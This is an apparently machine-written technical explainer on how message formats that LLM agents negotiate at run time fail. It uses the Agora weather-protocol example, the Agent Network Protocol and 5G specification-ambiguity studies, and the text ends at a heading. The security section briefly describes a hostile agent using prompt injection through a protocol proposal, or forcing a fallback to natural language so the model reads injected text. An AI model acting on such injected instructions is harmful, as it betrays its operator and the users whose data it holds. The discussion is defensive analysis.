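# How message formats negotiated between language-model agents fail

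## How two agents agree on a message format

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools, such as a database query or a web request. Some tasks need two agents with different owners, as when a tour company's agent asks a weather service's agent for a forecast. The two must share a message format, which defines what a message contains and what its parts mean. Traditionally, engineers agreed on a format in advance, wrote it up as a standard and programmed both ends by hand. Language models add two options. The agents can write to each other in ordinary English, which takes no preparation but requires model calls on every exchange. Or they can work out a format while running, write it down, and each generate code for their own side. Such formats take little compute to use and need no human programmer, but they can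 fail at several points, some of them hard to see from either end.

### From free text to code

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes and tries out Agora, a design for negotiated formats, and includes a worked example with two agents. Alice, which runs on Llama 3 405B, manages bookings for guided tours in London and warns customers when heavy rain is likely on their date. Bob is a forecast service built on GPT-4o. At first, Alice's model writes a question in English about the weather in London on 27 September 2024. Bob's model reads it, queries a database and writes back in English that the day will be rainy, with a temperature of 11 degrees Celsius and 12 mm of precipitation. Both models repeat this process for the next booking, although only the date has changed.

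After enough of these exchanges, Alice opens a negotiation. In its first message, it sets ground rules (keep the protocol simple and unambiguous, fix the exact format, ignore how messages travel) and suggests JSON, a common text notation that stores data in labelled fields. Bob answers with a full specification, and Alice accepts it in the third and final message. The finalised weather protocol has five fields.

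| Message | Field | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | date | text, as YYYY-MM-DD | day of the forecast |
| Request | location | text | place of the forecast |
| Reply | temperature | number | predicted temperature for that day, in °C |
| Reply | precipitation | number | predicted precipitation for that day, in mm |
| Reply | weatherCondition | text | "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy" |

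The text ends with one example, a cloudy day in New York with 22.5 degrees and 5.0 mm of precipitation. Alice can now ask about London by sending only `{"location": "London, UK", "date": "2024-09-27"}`.

The syntax of a message is its form, such as its braces, field names and date pattern. Its semantics is what the parts mean, for instance that the number under "temperature" is in degrees Celsius and refers to the place in the request. A schema formally specifies which fields a message has and what types of value they take, and a parser is the code that turns an incoming string into values a program can use. A parser with a schema can reject a reply that lacks a temperature, but it cannot check whether the temperature is in the right unit. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes this as the core problem of agent protocols, which formalise the structure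 of a request but do not manage the shared understanding of its terms. The weather protocol partly avoids this problem by stating the units in plain words, but it does not specify whether the temperature is the day's high or its mean.

A protocol document is a plain-text description of a message format and its meaning, which agents can exchange and agree on. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) identifies these documents as Agora's main novelty. Marro and colleagues require a protocol document to contain everything an agent needs to support the protocol, so most published internet standards would already qualify.

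Alice and Bob then each write a routine. This is ordinary code, usually written by a language model, that from then on handles messages in the agreed format without calling the model. Alice's routine builds the request and parses the reply. Bob's parses the request, looks up the forecast and builds the reply. They write their routines independently, and neither can count on seeing the other's code.

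### Loud and silent failure

Suppose Bob's routine puts the text "11 degrees" into the temperature field. Alice's parser expects a number, so the code stops. This is a loud failure, one that raises an error, so Alice's program can retry or hand the message to the model. Suppose instead that Bob's database stores temperatures in Fahrenheit and his routine copies the value without converting it to Celsius. Alice receives 52. The JSON parses and the field contains a number, so Alice passes on a forecast of 52°C for London in late September. This is a silent failure, one that delivers a wrong result that looks valid. A model reading the same figure in an English sentence might have flagged it as implausible, but a routine won't unless its author included a check for plausible temperatures.

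The unit mix-up is plausible. In the Agora Protocol project's usage example for its Python library, the sender's function requests a temperature in °C, but the description of the receiver's weather tool mentions a temperature without a unit, so the receiver's model has to assume one.

*The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) reports measurements of two faulty handshakes, one that produced an error and one that went unnoticed, though in protocols that engineers had fixed in advance. A handshake is the opening exchange in which two programs establish how they will communicate, and the study fed clients faulty answers during it. A client for the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, received a malformed answer, tried its one alternative and stopped with an error. A client for Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents, fetched a description advertising protocol version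 99.0.0. It completed its test tasks in the normal handshake time of 3 milliseconds and raised no warning. Agent2Agent checks the version with each request, so a real mismatch surfaces only at the first task, when the server rejects it. If the versions actually in use match, as they did in the test, the false claim never surfaces. These results don't give a failure rate for negotiated formats, but there too a false claim raises no error if no code checks it.

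It can be hard to tell whether a message was understood as intended. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must form a shared code to defuse a bomb, separates failures where the team had no code for the decisive message from failures where it had one but sent or read the message wrongly. It counts a message as understood only when the receiver's next move shows that it took the sender's meaning. Bob has no such evidence, because Alice's next request looks the same whether or not Alice understood the last forecast.

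### An Agora transaction, step by step

Agora is a meta-protocol: a set of fixed rules by which agents propose, accept and refer to other protocols. The rules are short. Alice sends Bob a JSON message over HTTPS, the ordinary encrypted web connection, with three fields:

- `protocolHash` identifies the protocol document. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text (Agora uses the SHA-1 method), and in practice any edit to the text yields a different one. No central registry has to hand out names.
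- `protocolSources` lists web addresses from which Bob can download the document.
- `body` holds the message itself, in the agreed format.

A message in plain English uses the same envelope, with a null hash, an empty list of sources, and the text in the body.

If Bob has no copy of the document, Bob downloads one from Alice's list or another repository, computes the hash, and stores the text if the two hashes match. A match shows that both agents have the same text, character for character, but the two models may still interpret it differently. The hash also carries no information about who wrote the document or with what intent.

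If Bob can't use the protocol, Bob returns a message with a single field, `status`, set to "rejected", and gives no reason. Otherwise Bob works out the answer with the model, a routine or both. Neither agent has to write code for the agreed format. An agent that receives few of these messages can let its model read each one while its busier counterpart runs a routine.

The reply has a status and a body. Bob may set the status to "failure" only for errors that the protocol document does not cover, such as a model that will not start. When the document prescribes an error message, Bob must return "success" and put the message in the body. "Success" therefore means that the exchange followed the rules, but Alice may still have no forecast. A routine that checks only the status will treat the error message as a forecast.

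When a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents can fall back to natural language, with a model handling the messages at each end again. They also use natural language for one-off questions and for negotiating new protocols. However, a silent failure does not trigger this fallback.

Agora also lets agents reuse protocols that others have negotiated. An agent can list the protocols it supports at a standard address, `/.wellknown`, and a protocol document can build on another by giving that document's hash and a source for it in a preamble. If Bob goes offline, Alice can use the weather protocol with a different forecast service. The specification has no rules for the negotiation itself. Alice and Bob negotiate in free text until Alice's model writes that it agrees.

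It is hard to tell how much Agora has changed since 2024. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, describes Agora as having request identifiers and timestamps in its messages, an error object that includes retry advice, and an "intent descriptor" in each protocol document. None of these appears in the 2024 specification, though the survey cites the 2024 work as its source. The Python library, at version 0.2.0, is labelled "Open Beta" and comes with a warning to expect breaking changes. In July 2025 Marro was still referring people to the 2024 paper for the research on Agora, in a message that Lorenzo Moriondo quoted on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. The 2024 text therefore seems a safer guide than the survey, which might lead a developer to wait for retry advice that other agents never send.

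### The Agent Network Protocol's sequence

Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, describe a similar scheme with more steps between agreement and use. Agent A first sends a natural-language request stating what it needs, what it will supply and what it expects back. The request also proposes candidate protocols, including the transport and data format. Agent B's model compares the request with B's capabilities. B can accept, refuse because it cannot do the job, or propose a different protocol, and the two continue negotiating until they agree or give up.

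Each agent then generates and deploys its code. Before starting formal communication, the agents agree on test data and use it to debug the protocol and both pieces of code together. If requirements change later, they repeat the whole sequence.

Chang and colleagues concede that negotiating a format for every conversation is slow and expensive, so they propose saving the result. Agents can reuse an earlier agreement as it stands or as the opening proposal in a new negotiation, and they can publish it for others. The white paper leaves open what incentive an agent's owner would have to publish an agreement.

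The joint test is the main difference from Agora, whose specification has no step between writing a routine and relying on it. A test could expose the Fahrenheit error before any customer saw it, provided the test data included a forecast whose correct values Alice already knew. The white paper proposes this sequence but reports no trial of it.

### What the demonstrations measured

Trials of Agora in 2024 used models that are now well out of date. In the weather example, negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost 0.043 US dollars in model calls, while an average exchange in English cost 0.020 dollars. The setup cost a little more than two English exchanges, so Alice and Bob save money from the third use.

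The second demonstration was a network of 100 agents, with 85 assistants that had tasks to complete and 15 servers that offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food. Marro and colleagues ran the agents on a mix of GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and gave the servers two kinds of database. A few assistants sent far more of the 1,000 queries than the rest. An assistant looked for an existing protocol document after three exchanges with a server on one type of task, and negotiated a new one after five. A server asked to negotiate after ten exchanges in English, counted across all assistants. The agents shared protocol documents through three databases.

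The whole run cost $7.67, while the same queries in English only cost $36.23, nearly five times as much. English conversation accounted for 54% of the $7.67, checking whether an existing protocol would fit for 22%, writing routines for 17%, and negotiation for only 6%. In some parts of the network, agents independently arrived at near-duplicate protocols, and the sender chose which one to use.

Eight of the 1,000 queries failed, all because Google's interface to Gemini did not respond, and the English-only network had such errors about as often. These failures are easy to notice, but Marro and colleagues give no figure for misread messages or wrong answers, which would have been more useful. Each assistant had to return a reply that fitted a given schema, but a wrong reply such as the Fahrenheit forecast would fit its schema too. The researchers had loaded dummy data into some of the databases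 themselves, so it seems they could have checked the answers to at least some of the queries.

Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, had pairs of commercial models negotiate a schema at run time and then use it to bargain over a procurement contract. In the main pairing, GPT-5.4 nano with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models agreed on a schema in 121 of 135 dialogues and closed the deal in 9. The task was hard for these models, which ran with their reasoning modes off. The same pair reached a deal in only about 1 of 118 dialogues in plain English, and a third of the planned cases had no acceptable deal. The low deal rate is therefore weak evidence against negotiated formats. Agreement on a schema also depended heavily on the pairing. Claude Haiku and Qwen Flash reached it in 98.5% of dialogues, and two copies of GPT-5.4 nano in 23%.

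Lee recorded little of what happened after the agents agreed on a schema. Lee did not log misunderstandings or check whether the agents' messages followed the schema. Each dialogue produced its own schema, so checking would have required a new verifier for each one, and Lee had no tool to generate them.

Lee's cost figures show that Agora's savings come from replacing the model altogether with routines. Lee's shorter notation saved only 5 to 6% of the cost of a turn, because a model still read and wrote every message, and the negotiation would have needed roughly 20 to 70 turns to recover its cost. Agora breaks even after three uses. But replacing the model, which makes the negotiated format worthwhile, also removes the only component likely to flag a forecast of 52 degrees as strange.

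### Where the sequence can break

In rough order of occurrence:

1. A proposal is text from an outside party, and a model that reads it may treat part of it as instructions, which is known as prompt injection.
2. The document that both agents accept may have no rule for a case that later turns up, or may permit several incompatible ones.
3. The two models may read the same sentence of the document differently.
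4. Either model may write a faulty routine, or the two parsers may extract different values from one message.
5. Both routines may contain the same mistake, in which case they agree with each other and are wrong.
6. A routine runs on its owner's machine, and a hostile counterpart may have shaped what the code does there.
7. Joint tests, where the agents run any, reach only the cases that the test data include.
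8. One side may change its database, its model or its code after the agreement, while the document and its hash stay exactly as they were.
9. The fallback to natural language starts only if a program or a model detects that something is wrong.

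## Four explanations of why negotiated formats fail

Writers on agent protocols give four main explanations of why negotiated formats fail, and each implies a different remedy. No one seems to have published a count of how often these formats fail or why, so all four explanations rest on argument, the contents of existing protocols, and tests of related problems.

### Agents can repair occasional failures

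Marro and colleagues attribute most of the risk to natural language and little to the agreed format. They call natural language inherently ambiguous and expect routines to cause fewer errors. In their example, someone asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit while the agent's tool returns Celsius, and the model has to know that both are units of temperature. If a protocol document names the unit, the model doesn't have to work it out in every exchange, as it would in English. On this repair view, the remaining failures are rare enough for the agents to resolve in English. In the Agent Network Protocol, agents also test the format together before using it, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on how well the models write code.

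*Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) goes further and treats failure as a normal part of coordination. In its motivating example, a storm closes a port and the routing system returns "Route Unavailable" to a logistics agent. The agent has no way to discuss alternatives, so a person has to take over. Under the proposed protocol, the agent would announce a goal, such as delivering a container within 200 km of the port, and warehouses and carriers would answer with offers. The agents carry out a plan only after they agree on it. If a carrier drops out or can't meet a condition, they revise the terms within the same interaction. At the end, a "dissolve" message cancels everything they agreed, including the format.

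The agents keep nothing after the interaction, so no old agreement can go out of date. But setup in the weather example cost more than two exchanges in English, so Alice and Bob would lose money if they discarded the format after each forecast. Correa de Sá and colleagues accept this overhead and concede that conventional interfaces may work better in stable domains.

They also limit how long agents may keep negotiating. They track uncertainty with entropy, a standard measure from information theory:

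H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the estimated probability that candidate message k fulfils the stated goal. H starts at H₀, and the agents must reduce it to (1 − τ)H₀ or less within a fixed number of rounds, where τ is a fraction the designer picks. Suppose Bob's reply could carry either 11 (Celsius) or 52 (Fahrenheit), and each seems equally likely to be what Alice wants. The entropy is then 1 bit, and with τ = 0.5 it must fall to 0.5. If discussion shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 and the agents may proceed. If they run out of rounds, they either retry with a simpler goal or use a small core vocabulary they agreed on in advance.

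However, the entropy is 0.47 whether the agents give a probability of 0.9 to the correct reading or to the wrong one. The test measures how sure the agents are, so two agents who are sure of the wrong unit will pass it.

The repair view in general has trouble with silent failures, because they give agents no reason to renegotiate. Most of the failures that Correa de Sá and colleagues list, such as missing capabilities, unmet constraints and insufficient permissions, are ones that some agent can report. Their proposal is also still conceptual, and they leave empirical tests to later work.

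### Prose leaves meaning open

*Beyond Message Passing* places the fault earlier, in how each agent interprets the words. The survey separates delivering a message, parsing it, and understanding it as the sender meant it. Agents can deliver and parse a request to book a flight to Springfield and still send the traveller to the wrong state, because Illinois and Massachusetts each have a Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which one. Most of the 18 protocols surveyed define transport and message structure fairly well, but few have explicit rules for asking clarifying questions, keeping context aligned, or checking what a result means. Developers then handle meaning in prompts and custom code, which differ between agents.

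The survey describes several ways this can go wrong. Two agents may apply different definitions of "high-risk" or "non-performing loan" to the same facts. If a model mistakes a proposal for a statement of fact, the agents disagree about what stage the conversation has reached and may deadlock. A model may also guess the meaning of a malformed value from context, and the resulting invention or refusal obscures the original format error. This last problem counts against the repair view, because handing a faulty message back to a model may hide the fault.

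The remedy is to write meaning down in a form that code can check. The format would specify units, permitted ranges and time zones for fields, and the conditions that must hold before and after each operation. Alice's code could then reject 52°C for London as out of range.

Agora scores surprisingly well in the survey. Only Agora and PXP, a protocol for data analysis by a person and a model together, get full marks for clarification, context and verification. Part of Agora's rating seems to rest on features that the 2024 specification lacks, such as the intent descriptor. The survey describes its scores as an interpretive summary. It also claims that the neglect of meaning is the main source of a growing, hidden maintenance burden in multi-agent systems, but gives no failure counts to support this.

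*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* describes a concrete version of the remedy and gives some test results. Before any task, two agents exchange the names of the vocabularies they support, pick one they share and lock it. Each vocabulary is a formal, versioned definition of terms and required parameters. If a request gives "New York" where the vocabulary requires an airport code, the software sends a structured query about that parameter. An agent without the vocabulary might assume JFK.

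The tests used open-domain questions and flight bookings. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the ambiguous items was as follows.

| Approach | Questions with several readings | Bookings with a missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 33% | 0% |
| Ask in natural language if unsure | 41% | 68% |
| Check against a schema, then query | 51% | 72% |
| The same, without the schema's candidate values | 35% | 72% |

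The candidate values mattered on the open-domain questions, where the model first had to realise that several readings existed, whereas on bookings it only had to notice a blank. A protocol document that uses "temperature" without specifying the day's high or its mean looks more like the open-domain questions, since nothing is visibly missing. But the comparison is loose because the study tested requests rather than protocol documents. The study also used a single run per condition and a simulated respondent that always answered correctly.

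These results also give the repair view some support, since just letting the model ask questions raised accuracy on bookings from 0 to 68%. But a routine includes questions only if its author wrote them in, so the agents would have to ask most of their questions before writing their code.

### The older dispute about checking meaning

Designers of agent languages tried to specify meaning formally in the 1990s. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, labels each message with a performative, which marks it as an assertion, request, query or other speech act. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* describes performatives as expressing an agent's attitude towards the content of a message. FIPA-ACL, a later language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, also builds on speech acts.

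*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) credits Labrou and Finin with perhaps the first serious attempt, in 1994, to give KQML a semantics. They defined each performative by the mental states of the sender and receiver before and after the message. Most such work described these states as beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. Roughly, Bob could correctly assert that it would rain only if he believed that it would.

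In 1998 Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge each objected that nobody could tell whether an agent complied with such a definition, because there is no principled way to attribute beliefs to an arbitrary program. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* gives the example of old software inside a wrapper that sends KQML or FIPA messages. The messages may look correct, but it is unclear what in the old software would count as a belief.

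Much of this objection doesn't apply to a protocol document, because the document describes messages. Anyone can check whether a reply contains a number under "temperature", and Alice can compare the number with another forecast. Wooldridge himself later worked on Agora with Marro and colleagues. The objection applies more strongly to Liquid Interfaces, which counts a message as valid only if it reduces uncertainty in the agents' shared understanding. An observer can read the declared goal but can't inspect that understanding.

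Another option is to define a protocol by the permitted order of messages, which an observer can check from a log. AgenTalk, a language covered in *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), does this with a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Different agent programs can run the same AgenTalk script and behave differently while all following the protocol. An observer could therefore confirm from a log that Bob replied at the right point in the sequence without being able to tell whether the reply was in Celsius.

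*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* separately criticizes FIPA-ACL for giving agents without identical copies of a vocabulary no way to align their terms. Messages had a field for naming a shared vocabulary, but the name was only a label. Agora's hash at least ensures that both agents hold an identical copy.

### The counterpart may be hostile

Both explanations above mostly assume that the two agents want the format to work. Security researchers don't assume this, for example in the threat-modelling study of agent protocols. In a negotiation, the other agent influences both what an agent's model reads and what its machine later runs.

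A hostile agent might also cause the other failures deliberately. Bob could write an ambiguous fee "per request" into a protocol document, let Alice assume that retries are free, and charge for each one. Correa de Sá and colleagues list the exploitation of partial agreement as a threat, along with false claims about capabilities, malicious goals and replayed negotiation messages. Bob could also exploit the fallback to natural language by sending a reply that breaks Alice's parser, so that Alice's model has to read the text and is exposed to prompt injection.

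Proof of identity helps only a little, because a cryptographic signature shows who claimed a capability but not whether the claim is true or complete, as Correa de Sá and colleagues concede. They would limit the damage with permissions that expire when the interaction ends. *Beyond Message Passing* recommends isolating untrusted input and restricting what each agent may do, so that the restrictions hold even if an attacker subverts the model. A locked vocabulary offers little protection, since a hostile agent can lie in valid messages. The layered architecture leaves security out of scope.

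The argument doesn't require attacks to be common, because a successful attack could reach everything Alice's agent has access to, including the customers' bookings, while a unit error spoils some forecasts.

### The format may be a minor part of the problem

Taxonomies of multi-agent system failures, such as MAST, draw attention to how agents coordinate and check their work. On this coordination view, agents can exchange correct messages and still fail at the task.

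In Agora's 100-agent demonstration, a restaurant agent that needs a meal delivered asks a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service asks a traffic agent whether the roads are clear enough. No agent knows the others' roles beyond its own exchanges. Marro and colleagues present this as a strength because the workflow forms without a central plan. But it also means that a meal could go to an old address even if every message followed its protocol document, and no agent would be in a position to notice.

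*Beyond Message Passing* describes several problems that also fit this explanation. Agents join and leave during a task, one agent's request starts another task inside the first, and an agent may crash while others wait for it. Generic error codes often don't distinguish a broken connection from a policy refusal, so the sender can't tell whether to retry. Agora's unexplained "rejected" status has a similar defect.

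Lee's procurement trial weakly supports the coordination view, since the main pair of models usually agreed on a schema but rarely closed a deal, whether or not they had a schema.

The remedy is to make someone responsible for the outcome and to check it independently. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a related measure for bargaining, in which software between the agents checks each message against the negotiation's rules before delivering it, and repairs violations where it can. The concern is that models may settle for an even split when a better trade exists, which no message parser would catch. An engineer who accepted the coordination view would put less effort into protocol documents and more into checking whether Alice's customers received correct warnings.

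### Where the explanations overlap and what divides them

One failure can fit all four explanations. If Alice receives 52 for London, the document may have been unclear about units, Bob may have lied, and nobody compared the figure with another source. The agents could have repaired the error in English, but nothing prompted them to. Designers also combine the remedies. Liquid Interfaces uses a fixed vocabulary when negotiation stalls, and the layered architecture has agents ask for clarification when a term is ambiguous.

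Some remedies conflict, however. Falling back to English helps honest agents recover, but it also gives attackers a direct route to the model. Strict checks on a counterpart's claims make fraud harder, but Correa de Sá and colleagues warn that these checks may exclude honest newcomers with no record. The right balance depends on five factual questions.

The case for specifying meaning depends most on how often two models read the same document differently. If they nearly always agree, ordinary prose is probably good enough, and formal vocabularies add work for little gain. If they often differ, both agents can follow the document faithfully and still exchange wrong data, and renegotiating in prose might reproduce the ambiguity.

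Errors in the generated code are easier to find if Alice's and Bob's models make different ones, because these tend to show up when the two programs exchange test messages. To find an error that both models make, the agents would need a correct answer from another source.

The value of a saved agreement depends on how long it stays valid. Agora and the Agent Network Protocol save money by reusing agreements, while Liquid Interfaces discards them to avoid stale assumptions. *Beyond Message Passing* warns that a field such as a user number can change from an integer to text without causing a transport error. If such changes are frequent, reusing agreements is risky, and repeatedly re-checking them reduces the savings.

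The strength of the security explanation depends on whether an agent can read and implement a stranger's proposal without obeying instructions hidden in it. If isolation and restricted permissions work reliably, hostile proposals are one engineering problem among several. Otherwise, negotiating with strangers will remain unsafe even with clearer documents.

The repair view depends on tests or recovery catching failures, including silent ones. If agents miss most silent failures, the failures that Marro and others consider occasional may be only the ones somebody noticed. On the coordination view, agents may instead catch most format errors and miss errors in other parts of the task.

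## Do two models read the same protocol document the same way?

Nobody seems to have given two models the same negotiated protocol document and compared how their routines treat the same messages. The closest evidence comes from network standards, where people wrote the implementations, and from coding tasks, where models wrote programs from short descriptions. In both, programs written from the same text often behaved differently. It is much harder to estimate from this evidence how often Alice and Bob would disagree.

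### Gaps and forks

If a document leaves a case open, two models can both follow it faithfully and still write incompatible code. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, define such open cases precisely enough to count them. They treat each side of a protocol as a state machine. At any moment a program is in some state s, which covers its open connections, its pending operations and the messages so far. When a message m arrives, the program moves to a next state s′ and may send some output o:

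(s, m) → (s′, o)

For a state s that the program can reach and a message m that can arrive in that state, let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the specification allows. If the set has exactly one member, the case is well specified. If it is empty, the specification has a gap and needs a new rule. If it has two or more members, there is a fork, which means the specification permits incompatible outcomes. Fixing a fork requires a narrower rule or a way for the two sides to settle the choice in their messages.

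A running program has to do something in every case, so when the protocol document leaves a choice open, whoever writes the code makes it, often without noticing. Dang and colleagues count a gap or fork in the document as consequential only if the behaviours it permits differ observably.

They distinguish four places where a specification can leave something open:

- **Trigger:** it is unclear whether a rule applies to this message in this state at all.
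- **Effect:** the receiver accepts the message, but the next state, the reply or the clean-up is open.
- **Ordering:** several steps are possible, and no rule fixes which comes first or whether they must happen together.
- **Eventuality:** no rule requires a step, such as a reply or the release of a resource, ever to happen.

### What SpecLens found in 5G standards

Dang and colleagues built a tool called SpecLens to search for gaps and forks in the standards for 5G mobile networks. These standards define the fields of each message formally and describe in prose what a receiver should do with them. The weather protocol has the same two parts but is much smaller.

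SpecLens first collects the text of one procedure, such as releasing a connection, along with the clauses it refers to. It then prompts a language model with narrow questions based on the four categories. For each suspected opening, the model must cite the relevant sections and describe a sequence of events that leads to it. The model also classifies the opening as a gap or a fork and lists two to four behaviours that the text permits. Ordinary code then compares these behaviours, so the model doesn't rate the severity of its own findings. The search repeats until two runs in a row produce at least 80% duplicates.

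SpecLens, run with GPT-5.4 mini on 36 procedures from six protocols, produced 197 findings. For 40 of them, a review of two existing implementations confirmed that they handled the case differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the standards and both accepted 145, bringing the number of supported findings to 185. Of those 145, 105 were forks, where the standard addressed the case but too loosely to fix one outcome, and 40 were gaps. Ninety-five of the 145 concerned the effect of a message.

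The two implementations were OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, open-source base-station software from independent teams. The researchers tested findings from all three models they tried, and in 60 cases the two programs behaved differently. In 32 of these, the programs took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In 16, they ended in different internal states, which only a later operation exposed, and in 12 they sent different notifications.

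One conflict concerns a command to release some of a phone's data sessions, which it lists by number. Live networks routinely produce lists that include sessions that are no longer active, but the standard has no rule for handling those numbers. OpenAirInterface skips them and releases the other sessions, while srsRAN rejects the whole command and drops the phone's entire connection.

If a setup request contains two data flows with the same identifier, OpenAirInterface keeps the first description and srsRAN keeps the last. Neither program breaks a rule and both report success, but the phone gets a different quality of service depending on the software. This failure is harder to spot than a dropped connection, which someone would probably notice.

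Stronger models didn't make the tool unnecessary. Dang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 entire specifications and a plain instruction to list every underspecification. Only 244 of the 530 findings (46%) held up on inspection. Another 185 treated deliberate freedom, such as an optional field or a decision left to the network operator, as a defect. The two models also fully recovered only 14 of the 36 SpecLens findings that the researchers used as a check. If Alice simply asked its model whether a draft was ambiguous, it should expect both false alarms and missed cases.

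The models running inside SpecLens also differed. Only 5 to 17% of the openings were found by all three, depending on how strictly the researchers matched them. Some of this disagreement is chance variation between runs, but it suggests that a second model checking a document would find problems the first one missed.

### Older standards have the same problem

Dang and colleagues also tried SpecLens on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses and is far older than 5G. After accepting an update, a DNS server must increase a serial number, but the standards allow any increase. When the researchers sent one update containing three changes, the server programs BIND and Knot raised the number by one and Technitium raised it by three. Ordinary lookups still work, but a program that predicts the next serial number from BIND's behavior would fail with Technitium.

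Human readers also disagree about much simpler texts. *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (Yen, Lévai and colleagues, 2020) examined 39 graduate students' implementations of ICMP, the 1981 internet standard behind the `ping` command. Of these, 24 sent replies that Linux's `ping` read correctly, 14 were faulty, and one didn't compile.

ICMP messages carry a checksum, a number that the receiver recomputes to detect damaged data. The standard specifies where the calculation begins but not where it ends, and the students came up with seven different ranges. Some of the faults were ordinary programming errors rather than misreadings, such as putting bytes in the wrong order.

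Yen and colleagues built a tool, SAGE, that translates each sentence of a standard into logical form and asks a person to rewrite any sentence that still has several meanings after automatic filtering. It found five such sentences in the ICMP standard. Tests of the generated code exposed six more sentences, all variants of one sentence, that left out something the code needed. After a person had rewritten these sentences, SAGE generated code that worked with Linux without errors.

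### Open points in the weather protocol

Alice's model accepted the weather protocol as "simple and unambiguous". As an illustration, the analysis below applies gaps and forks to the protocol's text, which Marro and colleagues did not examine in this way. Bob answers each request separately and keeps almost no state, so counting permitted replies makes more sense than counting next states.

| Open point | Form | Some readings that fit the text |
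|---|---|---|
| Time zone that fixes the date | fork | local time at the place; universal time; Bob's own time |
| Temperature of the day | fork | the high; the mean; the value at midday |
| Rain and snow on one day | fork | "rainy"; "snowy" |
| Millimetres of snow | fork | depth of the snow; water after melting |
| Unknown place | gap | an error message; empty fields; the nearest match |
| Date without a forecast | gap | an error message; empty fields; a seasonal average |

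The time zone hardly matters in London, which is at most an hour from universal time, but it matters more in Tokyo, where a day in universal time starts at nine in the morning. The choice between high and average temperature affects every reply. On a day that ranges from 7 to 15 degrees, Bob could send the high of 15 and Alice could tell customers to expect an average of 15.

The protocol's own example adds another problem, because it labels a day with 5.0 mm of precipitation "cloudy". If Alice's routine looks for the word "rainy" before sending a warning, it will miss any wet day that Bob labels "cloudy". A routine that checks the number of millimetres would catch those days, even though both routines follow the document.

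The place name is also loosely defined. The example uses "New York" without a country, while Alice sends "London, UK". If Bob's routine searches its database for an exact match, it may find nothing, and the document has no rule for unknown places.

Agora's "failure" status helps a little, since Bob can probably return it for an unknown place. But if Bob's routine returns "success" with zeros in the number fields, Alice's customers get a forecast of 0°C and no rain.

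The models have little room to disagree about the order of messages, because each exchange has one request and one reply. It is less clear whether a reply must eventually come. Alice's ground rules left message delivery out of the negotiation, so the document doesn't require Bob to answer or specify when Alice should stop waiting.

Short additions to the document would settle most of these points. It could define temperature as the forecast high and specify that times are local to the place. For cases the document leaves out, Dang and colleagues suggest a template for describing what the receiver does with a message and what it does if a condition fails. Bob's version might require a reply with a single `error` field whenever there is no forecast for the place and date.

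Finding the omissions with SpecLens could cost more than the agreement saves. Each finding in the 5G study cost between $0.08 and $0.38, more than the $0.043 that Alice and Bob spent on their whole setup. A short document should be cheaper to search than a 5G procedure, and agents that use the same document could split the cost. But a pair that exchanges a few forecasts would probably do better with plain English.

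### How far the 5G results carry over

The 5G study is good evidence that careful drafting still leaves some points open to interpretation. Experts write and revise these standards over years, yet the text still permits behaviours that conflict in working software. Alice and Bob agreed on their protocol document in only three messages. Any format that pairs a formal list of fields with a prose description can have the same weakness.

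The study can't give a failure rate for negotiated formats. The researchers went looking for the 60 divergences, so the count doesn't show how often ordinary traffic runs into one. Dang and colleagues also have no estimate of how many openings SpecLens missed. 5G procedures have many states and optional fields that can combine in unforeseen ways, so a protocol with five fields should have far fewer openings.

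But many of the 5G cases require an unusual message, such as a stale session number, whereas the meaning of "temperature" is ambiguous in every reply Bob sends. A short document could therefore have few ambiguities and still fail all the time.

Another difference is that human teams wrote OpenAirInterface and srsRAN. Where a specification leaves a case open, those teams may resolve it differently from two language models that learned from much the same text. The models might share a convention, such as reporting the daily high, and so agree even though the document permits other readings. They might also share a mistaken convention, which the section on common mistakes covers.

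### How open points add up

Suppose a document has ten open points and two models have a 95% chance of reading each one alike. If the points are independent, the chance that the models agree on all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose two models agree on the meaning of each point in a protocol document 95% of the time, independently of the other points. Their chance of agreeing on every point is about 60% for a document with ten points and 36% for one with 20. To have a 95% chance of full agreement on ten points, they would need to agree on each one about 99.5% of the time. The per-point rate of 95% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real rate for negotiated documents.

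Disagreements on the ten points are probably not independent. Two models with similar training may agree on nearly everything, while a less similar pair may differ on several points at once. If the disagreements always occurred together, the chance of full agreement would be 95%. If no two ever occurred together, it would be 50%, because each point would account for a separate 5% of cases. The 60% figure lies between these limits, and similar training probably raises the true value.

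The 95% would be hard to estimate. A natural method is to ask a model for several versions and check whether they match, but they can match even when the text is ambiguous. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a coding task that doesn't specify what to do if the second of two words is empty. When Qwen3.6-Flash formalised the task under two different languages, its answers mostly treated the correct result as true under one language and false under the other. Repeated sampling under either language alone would have made the task look clear.

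### Tests with several models

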